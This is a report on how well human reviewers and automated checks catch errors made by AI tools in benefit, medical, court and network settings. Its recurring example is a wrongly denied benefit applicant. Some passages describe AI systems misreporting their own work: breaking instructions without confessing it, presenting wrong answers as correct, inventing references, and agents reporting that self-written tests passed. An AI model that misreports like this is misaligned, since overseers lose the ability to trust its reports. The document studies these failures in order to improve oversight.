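Reviewers might not have to search for a model's errors if the model reported them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to do this. After its answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a separate report that lists the instructions it had to follow, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the report only for honesty, and reporting a violation never lowers the answer's score.

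In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, then wrote in the report that it had not complied. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction without reporting it in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases, including those with no violation. If a model broke instructions in 20 percent of cases, that rate would mean 22 percent of the violations went unreported.

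OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from unclear instructions or from mistakes the model had not detected. Confessions are therefore better at revealing shortcuts than mistakes the model has not detected. The language model that explained Marta's denial could have reported that it never compared her income with the register, because the list of executed steps showed this. But it could not have reported that the income was wrong if it saw only the figure of $6,933.

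Such reporting can also change when a developer retrains a model. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (September 2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues used the same procedure 20 times to train a small model to combine four numbers into a calculation that reaches a target. The model first learned from examples of admitting failure, but further training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34 and 49 percent of the problems and admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures. In 9 to 28 percent of failures, they presented a wrong solution as correct, and some other answers ended without doing either.

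Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters rounding in the last decimal places, and the rate of admission ranged from 19 to 85 percent. They attribute the instability to the reward, which did little to constrain this behavior. Use of a harmless polite phrase varied just as widely when training did not specify when to use it. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the question, 19 of 20 versions still used it correctly every time at the end of training.

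Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier behavior when it failed roughly halved the spread between versions, though the small model then solved somewhat fewer problems. The large spread also appeared in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but smaller tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show one as large. An agency should therefore give each new version of a model some tasks that it is bound to fail and count how often it reports failure, even if the new version is as accurate as the old one.

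Software cannot yet reliably detect when a model's statements contradict what it has learned. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors in *Did you lie?* and concluded that the detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Rules, reviewers and planted errors

A fixed rule always gives the same result on the same query and can run on all 10,000 applications, but it catches only the errors its author anticipated. A language model might catch an error that no rule covers, such as treating "closed" as "denied", then miss the same error in the next report.

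This difference suggests letting a rule with few false alarms stop the work on its own, but sending a model's comments to a person first. If most of the comments are false or trivial, as they may have been in Song's experiment, letting each one block a case would delay many correct decisions. When the person confirms a comment, an engineer can often turn it into a rule. For example, the rule "count only applications with a denial date" would catch the director's scope error every month. The AI reviewer's instructions should leave out unaudited claims about the tool's accuracy, because such claims led Lijo's AI reviewer to skip checks.

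Detection rates for planted errors probably overstate how well either kind of check would catch real ones. Someone has to think of each error before planting it, and it often contradicts something nearby. In Marta's case, by contrast, the false income, high score and written explanation all agreed, because each came from the step before. Studies by Yan and colleagues and by Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by using mistakes that agents and task authors had really made, but this was possible only because reference answers or expert revisions already existed.

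An agency can build a similar collection from its own mistakes. Each time an appeal or a manual audit overturns a decision, staff save the file as it stood before the correction and add it to a set used to test rules and reviewers. Marta's file would belong in this set. Staff also add correct cases to measure false alarms. The set will still lack errors that no appeal or audit uncovered, and those may be the hardest to detect.

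## Experiments on human reviewers

A warning from a rule or an AI reviewer has no effect until a person acts on it, and many errors reach that person without a warning. Researchers have tested how well people catch errors, often by planting them.

### Radiologists with a tool that was wrong on purpose

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the scale doctors use to record how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had only simulated one. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. They made 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

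| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was weaker among more experienced readers, but even the most experienced got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop could be larger or smaller in a hospital. The readers may have been more suspicious than they are at work because almost a third of the 40 suggestions were wrong, but they may also have been less careful because no patient depended on their ratings.

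People also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Marta's caseworker might have accepted the $6,933 figure just as readily from a supervisor.

Reviewers can also be misled when a tool gives no warning. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. If the same proportional drop applied at Marta's agency, a reviewer who would normally find 40 of the 80 errors among unflagged cases would find 22.

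### Physicians with wrong advice from a language model

In one randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of them, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other half. The course did not prevent this effect. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

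*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, September 2026) reports a test in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but a computer decided at random whether the doctor would see its suggestions. For comparison, the researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without having seen its suggestions.

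When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 percent of consultations with the display and 38.8 percent without it. Doctors would therefore have made many of these mistakes unaided, because the cases were hard. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. An agency that measures automation bias by counting how often staff agree with wrong results will overestimate it unless it compares that count with how often staff make the same mistakes unaided.

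The assistant also helped doctors find the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three, and the right one was among them in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Reviewers can also ignore good advice. In an earlier trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 working alone reached a median score of 92 percent on difficult written cases. Physicians with access to it scored 76 percent, and those without it 74 percent. Sánchez suggests that people benefit from AI when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on an image, but checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial in the review tested this explanation. If it is right, Marta's income should be easy to check, provided that someone shows the caseworker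 the line on the slip with the pay period.

### A discriminatory tool and a fair one

Reviewers are also supposed to stop a tool from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how the European Commission's research service tested whether they do. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and play a game that involved repaying a loan, then used the results to train models that predict who will do well.

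Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favored men and Germans. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

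The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

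The AI advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. A tool's bias can therefore affect outcomes even when reviewers often disagree with it, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many decisions.

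The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices whichever AI they used. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and participants asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test this.

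Choosing people for an arithmetic task in an online experiment is very different from hiring them. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on reviewers to correct a tool that uses a forbidden attribute when staff could find that attribute in the model's list of inputs and remove it.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for important decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green argues that such rules assume people can spot an algorithm's errors, while most of the research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

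On this view, a rule that requires human oversight can be worse than having no rule, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. When the tool does harm, the agency and the software company can blame that person. Marta's agency, for example, could truthfully write that a caseworker had approved her denial.

Green does not want to leave decisions to the software alone. He would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show good evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the tool until it had approval.

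One reply is that oversight fails when nobody has designed it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organization assigns particular people, trains them, and gives them the knowledge to recognize problems and the means to intervene. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, which cannot be established from a signature on a file. They also want someone to monitor results over weeks, because a caseworker who sees one file at a time cannot notice that the tool is mishandling all pay slips from one employer.

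The EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also lists mistaken assumptions about reviewers and calls for evidence-based designs. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but the Commission's experiment suggests that a warning may have little effect.

Both sides accept oversight that has evidence behind it, but they differ mainly in what an agency may do before it has that evidence. Green's answer seems safer for a tool that can cut off a family's food money, because a trial on closed cases can supply much of the evidence without affecting anyone. Most of the experiments above cannot show whether redesign makes reviewers good enough, because their reviewers got the AI's output with little help in checking it. Two experiments from 2026 gave reviewers more support.

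### Three human gates in a research pipeline

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science studies from the research question to the draft paper. They made 280 runs, 200 of them in the main experiment. In 100 of these, the model also wrote the code that prepared the data and calculated the results, and each stage led straight to the next.

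In the other 100 runs, the model did only the reasoning and writing, while fixed programs handled the data and statistics. A person also had to approve the research question, then the research design before the final results were visible, and finally the finished work before publication. Three experts then looked for critical defects in each run, such as an unworkable question, an invented reference or a conclusion that the results did not support.

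The unconstrained pipeline failed in 72 percent of runs and the constrained one in 16 percent. The gap was widest for a set of Chinese population registers from the 18th to early 20th centuries, where the rates were 88 and 16 percent. The model's training data probably contained little about these registers.

Zhu and colleagues did not count a run as a failure if the person at the final review refused to approve the study because of a flaw, since the review had stopped the error. In one such run, the model compared rural Chinese people who had gained health insurance with city dwellers. A fixed program's test showed that the two groups had already been developing differently before the insurance began. The AI reviewers at first understated this problem, but the person at the final review refused to approve the paper.

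The failure rates favour the constrained pipeline because only it could refuse, and a refusal counted as a success. That scoring makes sense if the aim is to keep false claims out of print, but a gate that refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. The quality of the research designs gives a fairer comparison. The experts found a credible design in 65 of the constrained runs and 31 of the unconstrained ones. Weak designs fell by about half, from 69 to 35, while counted failures fell by more than three quarters. Since only 16 constrained runs counted as failures for any reason, at least 19 with weak designs presumably ended in a refusal.

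A benefit agency should count refusals separately because a household whose case is stopped by a check is still waiting for food money, whereas leaving a paper unpublished harms no one.

Zhu and colleagues made another 80 runs with two of the datasets to separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed programs.

| Failed runs | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
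| The model writes the data code | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Across all 80 runs, 11 of the 40 with fixed programs failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without them. Grouping the same runs by gates, 13 of the 40 with gates failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without. If gates had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. If fixed programs had no effect, the difference found for them would occur by chance only about once in 75 times. The scoring of refusals also favors the gates. The paper therefore has stronger evidence for fixed programs than for human attention, which its title credits.

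It is less clear how the fixed programs helped. In the main experiment, errors in handling data were the main fault in only one failed run of each pipeline. Invented references and other fabrications fell the most, from 21 runs to 3. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the people at the gates spent or what they looked at, so an agency cannot learn from the experiment how to run a gate.

### Cited advice for court reviewers

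When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff still have to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report that attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Law students working for the researchers reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should have resulted in a smaller award, and 32 percent needed a correction before judgment was granted.

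The researchers built an assistant that works through each requirement in four steps:

1. Software converts the case file into text and finds the relevant pages.
2. A language model picks out the quotes and tables it needs.
3. Ordinary software looks for each of these in the original file and discards any it cannot find.
4. The language model writes a recommendation from what is left, with links to the highlighted passages.

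This order would have stopped the invented court quotation in Deloitte's report, because software would have found no such passage. It doesn't stop the model from misreading or overlooking a real passage.

In the experiment, 66 other law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant took 26 percent less time per requirement, and their average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. On three requirements, their errors fell by 47 to 62 percent. The published rates correspond to the following counts, with 204 reviews in each group.

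| Requirement | Defects found without assistant | Defects found with assistant | False alarms without assistant | False alarms with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 42 | 23 |
| Balance of the debt | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 26 | 9 |
| Debtor's address | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 25 | 9 |
| Request does not exceed the original claim | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 13 | 18 |

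On the first three requirements, almost all of the gain came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 93 to 41, while defects found rose only from 53 to 55. Unassisted students often rejected valid claims, perhaps because they could not find the evidence in a file that averages 55 pages. In the last row, total errors barely changed, from 20 to 19, but students with the assistant found 17 of the 18 excessive requests, compared with 11 for students without it. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this improvement in detection, which was the largest. The numbers of defects are small, and some cases appear more than once because several students reviewed them.

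Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted a few that unassisted students had avoided. Both groups worked from a checklist and had more time than court staff, so the results might differ in a courthouse. Staff who have four minutes may gain more from links to the right page, or they may not have time to follow them.

### Eight review steps

Both experiments changed several things at once, so the evidence for any single step is weaker than the headline results suggest. The table shows how eight commonly proposed steps would apply to Marta's agency.

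| Step | In Marta's agency | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The caseworker enters the pay period and income from the slip before seeing the tool's figures | Experiments that did not isolate the step |
| Source links | Each figure opens the document it came from | An experiment that did not isolate the step |
| Written reasons | The caseworker writes down which evidence supports the decision | Argument alone |
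| Second reader | Another caseworker reviews a denial without seeing the first review | Argument alone |
| Planted test cases | Staff put files with known errors into the queue | Argument alone for live use |
| Workload limit | The agency caps the number of files per day | Argument alone |
| Power to stop | A caseworker can hold a letter or a whole batch | An experiment that did not isolate the step |
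| Routing | Rules decide which cases a person reads | Experiments on the rules, but not on the reviewers' results |

### Judging before seeing the output

A caseworker who sees $6,933 first may read the file looking for evidence to confirm it. European Union guidance suggests asking for the reviewer's own decision first when time allows.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed each of 50 physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four questions, received advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Scores rose from 47 to 65 percent among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black female patient. Answering first evidently did not stop the physicians from accepting good advice.

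The experiment does not show whether judging first protects anyone from bad advice, because every physician answered first and no group saw the advice before answering. A proper test would randomize whether reviewers give an initial answer before seeing the advice, and would include wrong advice. Until someone runs one, the best reason to ask reviewers to judge first may be that the agency can store both answers and count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the tool's advice.

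The information the reviewer sees also matters. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had done better than either alone. They concluded that part of the gain probably came from people knowing things the model did not. A caseworker has this advantage only when making a first judgment from the slip itself instead of the tool's extracted text.

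### Links to the source

The court experiment is the best evidence that source links help, but it had no group that saw the assistant's recommendations without the links. Some of the benefit may have come from the recommendations alone, which were more accurate than the unassisted students on every requirement.

Access to sources does not guarantee a useful check. Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Afterwards, the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A link to the exact passage may work better than an open search because it gives reviewers less opportunity to collect only supporting evidence, but the experiment did not compare the two.

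The agency also has to decide how much of the document to show. A link that displays only "1,600" would confirm the amount but hide the missing pay period, so the link should open the whole slip. Links also cannot reveal a document the tool never searched for. In Marta's case, a link to the wage register would have opened a genuine record belonging to the other Marta Ruiz.

### Written reasons

The case for making reviewers write down their reasons rests on argument alone. Sánchez cites an opinion article by Sokol, who recommends that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and that the reason not simply be that the system made it. The agency could then see and study disagreements. Marta's caseworker gave the reason "income over limit", but it came from a menu and repeated the tool's conclusion. A question about where the pay period appears on the slip would be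 harder to answer without looking.

Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a GPT-4 model, after telling them that it was usually but not always right. The model was right on 75 percent of the questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

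These participants read arguments instead of writing them, so the result does not show that written reasons work. It does suggest that the agency could also try having the tool display the best case for approval next to its recommendation on likely denials, where a mistake hurts a household most. For example, the tool could display, "If this slip covers a month, income is $1,600 and the household qualifies."

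### A second reader

Many organizations require two people to approve an important decision, and the European Union guidance proposes this "four-eyes principle". None of the experiments here tested adding a second person to a review that already uses AI. In theory, the benefit depends on whether the two people miss different errors, so the second caseworker should work from the original documents without seeing the tool's score or the first caseworker's decision.

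The largest trial in Sánchez's review compared AI with a second reader. Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and the reading workload was 44 percent lower. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76.

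A second human reading is therefore not always the best use of staff time. But the Swedish result depends on a tool that had proved accurate at one narrow task, using images that contain most of the evidence. A benefits agency has less reason to expect the same result, and could start by having a second person review only the denials.

### Planted test cases

The mammogram study tested reviewers by planting errors, and an agency can do the same during ordinary work. Staff copy a closed file, change one fact in the copy, put the copy in the queue and make sure no letter can go out. If caseworkers catch 30 of 50 planted errors in a month, their true detection rate for such errors is probably between 46 and 72 percent.

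The result is weak evidence about any individual caseworker. One who catches 60 percent of errors on average will catch at most one out of five about 9 percent of the time, so managers shouldn't discipline anyone over a handful of test cases. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, as in the tests of AI reviewers.

The experiments here did not test whether planted cases also make reviewers more careful. The European Union guidance cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias afterwards. This is a reason to tell caseworkers promptly which planted errors they missed. Such feedback is also more specific than the general AI course that failed to protect the 44 physicians.

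### Limits on workload

The law students who produced the reference answers for the court study took an average of 14.1 minutes per case, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys have. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues found defects in 6 that should have prevented judgment. Lack of time is a plausible reason the court missed these defects, but the students also had detailed guidelines, and no experiment here changed only the workload. The case for limiting workload therefore rests on argument, including the calculations of how much time a check is worth.

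A limit also gives staff time but doesn't ensure that they use it. Marta's caseworker had sixty files, which allows eight minutes each in an eight-hour day, but spent 48 seconds on hers. The agency should set the limit by timing careful reviews of real files, including difficult ones, and then use planted cases to check whether reviewers catch more errors.

### The power to stop a decision

The Robodebt compliance officer Colleen Taylor recognized and reported the problem but could not stop the letters. Gaube and colleagues warn that organizations may make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. In the research pipeline, by contrast, a refusal at the gate kept a paper from publication. The failure rate was lower with gates, which fits the idea that the power to refuse matters. But the gates also added human attention at fixed points, and there was no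 comparison group of reviewers who could comment but not refuse.

Reviewers may not override a system even when they have the formal power to do so. The professionals in the Commission's experiment could override the AI at any time, yet those interviewed were reluctant to challenge their employers' guidelines. According to the European Union guidance, reviewers can use their power only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system. An agency that counted holds against a caseworker's productivity would discourage holds, even if its rules allowed them.

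The power to hold letters should also match how many letters an error could affect. A caseworker who notices that the tool treated a monthly slip as weekly should be able to hold Marta's letter at once. A supervisor then needs to be able to hold every letter that depends on the same default until someone has checked the slips.

### Choosing which cases a person reads

Most agencies cannot have a person examine every case closely, so they use a rule to select some. A common rule sends a case to a reviewer if the model's confidence score is below a threshold. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested this rule with 1,200 questions that members of the British parliament had asked the prime minister. GPT-4o sorted the questions into 21 topics under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the model saw examples or explained its reasoning.

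The set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2 to 70.3 percent compared with human coding. But with the same threshold of 0.99, the share of answers flagged for review ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent. This was partly because the score came from one point in the model's output, which in some set-ups could fall before the final answer. A manager who had approved "human review below 0.99" would not have known whether this meant reviewing about 11 cases or almost 500.

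Another rule is to run several set-ups and send a case to a person when they disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have flagged about 291 questions for review. It would have missed another 191 on which all eight set-ups gave the same answer but the human coding differed. The rule would have flagged fewer than half of the main set-up's errors, about 173 of 364, although some of the human codes may be debatable.

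Yorke did not have people review the selected answers, so the study measures how many cases a rule selects, not how many errors reviewers would correct. Before using any rule, an agency should run it on cases with known answers and count the errors among the cases it does not select. Once the tool is in use, reviewers should also get a random sample of the unselected cases, mixed in with the selected ones and with nothing to show which is which. If reviewers can see that a case was not flagged, they might check it less closely, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have done.

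## What field studies and surveys show about checks in use

Field studies are weak evidence about what share of errors a check catches, because the true number of errors in live use is usually unknown. They are better evidence about false alarms, because live data are messier than test data, and about whether people do the checks they are supposed to do.

### Four weeks on a live network

In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied a large cloud provider's major outages over five years and found that wrong inputs to its network controller had caused more than a third of them, more than any other cause. The controller is a program that decides every few minutes which routes data takes between the provider's sites. It needs a table of the amount of traffic between each pair of places and a map of the network's links and their capacity.

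In one outage, a program assembled the network map before every router had reported, so about a third of the available capacity was missing from the map. The controller calculated the best possible routes for that map, and the network became congested. The provider's fixed checks tested whether the map or any region on it was empty, and neither was. Like the map, Marta's $6,933 is possible but wrong, so it passes a rule that incomes must be below $10,000.

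CrossCheck compares the inputs with what the routers measure. Traffic that leaves one end of a link should arrive at the other, and traffic that enters a router should leave it. This gives five estimates of the traffic on each link. In the following example, adapted from the paper, a fault has set both counters on one link to zero.

| Estimate of the traffic on the link | Value |
|---|---|
| Counter at the sending end | 0 |
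| Counter at the receiving end | 0 |
| Traffic that the demand table implies | 81 |
| Sending router's other links (100 + 40 + 60 in, 50 + 70 out) | 80 |
| Receiving router's other links | 79 |

The last three agree to within 5 percent and outvote the counters, so CrossCheck puts the traffic at about 80. It settles the links with the clearest votes first and uses those to settle the rest. The demand table gets a vote even though it is one of the inputs under test, because it does not depend on the counters and can therefore outvote a counter fault. In a simulation with 30 percent of the counters faulty, false alarms were almost as common without the table's vote as with no voting at all.

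CrossCheck then compares the demand table with the settled traffic on every link. An error in the table shows up along whole routes, while a faulty router disturbs only the links around it. CrossCheck accepts the table if it matches the settled traffic to within about 5.6 percent on more than 71.4 percent of the links. Krentsel and colleagues set these limits using two weeks of data that they assumed were free of errors.

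CrossCheck ran for four weeks alongside the live controller, which did not receive its verdicts, and raised no false alarms. During that time, a new software release made one copy of the demand database count all traffic twice. The provider's fixed checks missed the error and staff took nearly three days to find it, but CrossCheck detected it. The live controller used a different copy, so there was no outage, although the doubled figures reached some less important planning systems.

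Four weeks without a false alarm is a strong result for a controller that makes a decision every five minutes, since a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean almost three false alarms a day. The evidence on detection is much weaker. The doubled demand was the only known wrong input in those four weeks, and it was a very large error. A check that catches only half of all wrong inputs would have had an even chance of catching it. Nobody counted smaller errors that both CrossCheck and the staff may have missed, and an error already present during the first two weeks would have become part of CrossCheck's baseline. In simulations of the same network, CrossCheck caught every case in which at least 5 percent of the traffic was missing from the table, and 74 percent of those in which 2 to 3 percent was missing.

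### Why a benefits office has less to compare

The provider's network has on the order of a thousand links, and the estimates for each link come from different parts of the routers. In five years of outage records, Krentsel and colleagues found no case in which two of the three kinds of router signal were faulty at the same time.

Marta's agency has only a few figures for each household. Suppose her pay slip is from the end of March and also shows her earnings since January, and the tool has found the right entry in the wage register.

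| Source | Figure | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on the slip, read as weekly | $1,600 | $6,933 |
| Earnings since January, on the slip | $4,800 | $1,600 |
| Wage register, previous quarter | $4,800 | $1,600 |
| Marta's statement on the form | $1,600 | $1,600 |

Three figures contradict the tool's, so a program could have held Marta's letter. But relying on the majority is less reliable here than on a network. The slip and the register both depend on her employer's payroll, so one payroll mistake could affect both. Income also changes from month to month, whereas traffic rarely disappears between the two ends of a link. If Marta had lost half her hours in March, the older figures would have outnumbered a correct reading of her slip. The agency should therefore review the file when the figures disagree, rather than correct the tool's figure to match the majority.

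CrossCheck's last step would suit the agency even less. It tolerates local disagreements because a few odd links do not make the demand table wrong, but at the agency each local disagreement concerns a household. Suppose the sources normally agree for 7,500 of 10,000 households, and the agency copies the limit of 71.4 percent. If the tool then misreads 200 monthly slips as weekly, agreement falls to 73 percent at worst, which is still above the limit, so there is no alarm. The agency would have to compare the sources for each household as well as for the whole batch.

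### How a model passes a test on broken data

Krentsel and colleagues made keeping false alarms rare their top priority because engineers stop trusting a check that is often wrong. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) describes how this happened at Meta. Meta retrains many of its models every few hours or days on the latest data. Before a new version goes live, software tests it on a small part of that data held back from training.

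This test can miss broken data because the held-back data usually contain the same errors. Suppose a software update at Marta's agency makes the tool read every monthly slip as weekly throughout June, and caseworkers deny applications because of the inflated incomes. A model trained on most of June's cases will predict the remaining June denials very well, because they were based on the same false incomes. Even after engineers fix the fault and the live data are correct again, the model can keep making errors it learned from the broken data.

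Meta's engineers first tried a simple alert that went off if the share of filled-in values in any column of data fell by more than 30 percent. Some models used tens of thousands of columns, and the alerts raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some engineers got better results by adjusting the limits by hand, but this took too much work, and they eventually gave up on the method.

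The replacement, called GATE, groups columns that tend to change together, such as whether a user watched a video for one, two or five seconds. For each column, it calculates six statistics, including the average and the share of filled-in values, and measures how unusual each is compared with the previous week. It then averages these scores within each group and raises one alert for the day if the overall pattern differs from that of earlier days. In one case, engineers had spent several days trying to explain a drop in a model's performance. The group GATE scored as most unusual was mostly audio columns, which suggested a fault in the sound.

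The researchers tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month and at least 20,000 columns. When every method was set to catch 90 percent of the bad days, GATE's alerts were right 2.1 times as often, on average, as those of an earlier method. A month is a short test, and the first dataset had only about five to ten bad days, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count.

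A day counted as bad only if the model's overall performance visibly fell or users clicked much less than usual, so an error that affects only families with twins might never count. Averaging within groups could also hide a single broken column, such as the pay period, among many sound ones. GATE is better suited to a company that can tolerate small errors in its recommendations than to an agency that has to get each household right.

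### Faults between parts that work

Before CrossCheck could run on the live network, its developers had to correct two mismatches between the router counts and the demand table. Some routers counted the address labels attached to each packet of data, which the table left out, so the table was consistently about 2 percent lower than their counts. The routers also counted traffic that left a data center and came straight back. Neither measurement was faulty, but they covered slightly different things.

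Testing each part separately cannot find such a mismatch. Marta's pay-slip reader passes its test if it returns 1,600 for a slip that shows $1,600. The next program passes if it converts $1,600 a week to $6,933 a month. Both work as designed, but the pay period is lost between them. To find this fault, engineers have to send a monthly slip through the whole chain and compare the final income with the correct figure. The outage with the incomplete map was similar, because the route calculation would have passed any test that used a complete map.

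Checks can also get lost when a tool moves from the analyst who built it to the people who run it. Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about this move. Analysts often build a first version in a notebook, a document in which they run code piece by piece and see each result. They may notice at once that a table has lost rows. When the same code later runs unattended every night, nobody sees the table, and someone has to build an automatic check to catch what the analyst would have seen. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt". An analyst at Marta's agency could have noticed during development that the merge turned 10,000 rows into 9,700, fixed it for that day's file and never written a check.

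Shome and colleagues list 23 changes that practitioners make during the move, including data unit tests, checks that stop a run, saved copies of the data between steps, alerts about unusual predictions and an audit trail. One participant also recommended writing down what each column means and how the data were collected, which would help with mismatches like the one between gross and net pay. Some of the changes conflict with other aims. For example, privacy rules may prevent a team from monitoring the data that would reveal an error. Teams that work separately save time on coordination, but failures between them can go unnoticed.

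Eight of the 13 participants raised testing and ten raised monitoring, but these counts do not measure how many organizations run such checks. The researchers also recruited through their own networks and social media, so the 13 are not a representative sample of the field.

### Trusting the tests

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used AI agents to write software, 12 of them daily. They found that developers oversaw agents in four ways. Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it while it ran, and reviewed the result. Laws and experiments tend to focus on reviewing the result, although a limit set in advance can prevent an error that a reviewer might miss.

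Developers found code written by agents hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. Relying on tests makes sense when the tests are good and mistakes are easy to undo. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may reflect the same misunderstanding as the code. For example, an agent that wrongly assumed everyone is paid weekly could write a pay converter, test it on three weekly pay slips, and report that all tests passed.

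Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, because developers elsewhere were often reluctant to discuss confidential work. The study shows that skilled people use this shortcut, but it did not measure how common the shortcut is or how many errors it lets through. Caseworkers might rely even more on a green tick, since they usually cannot read the code behind it.

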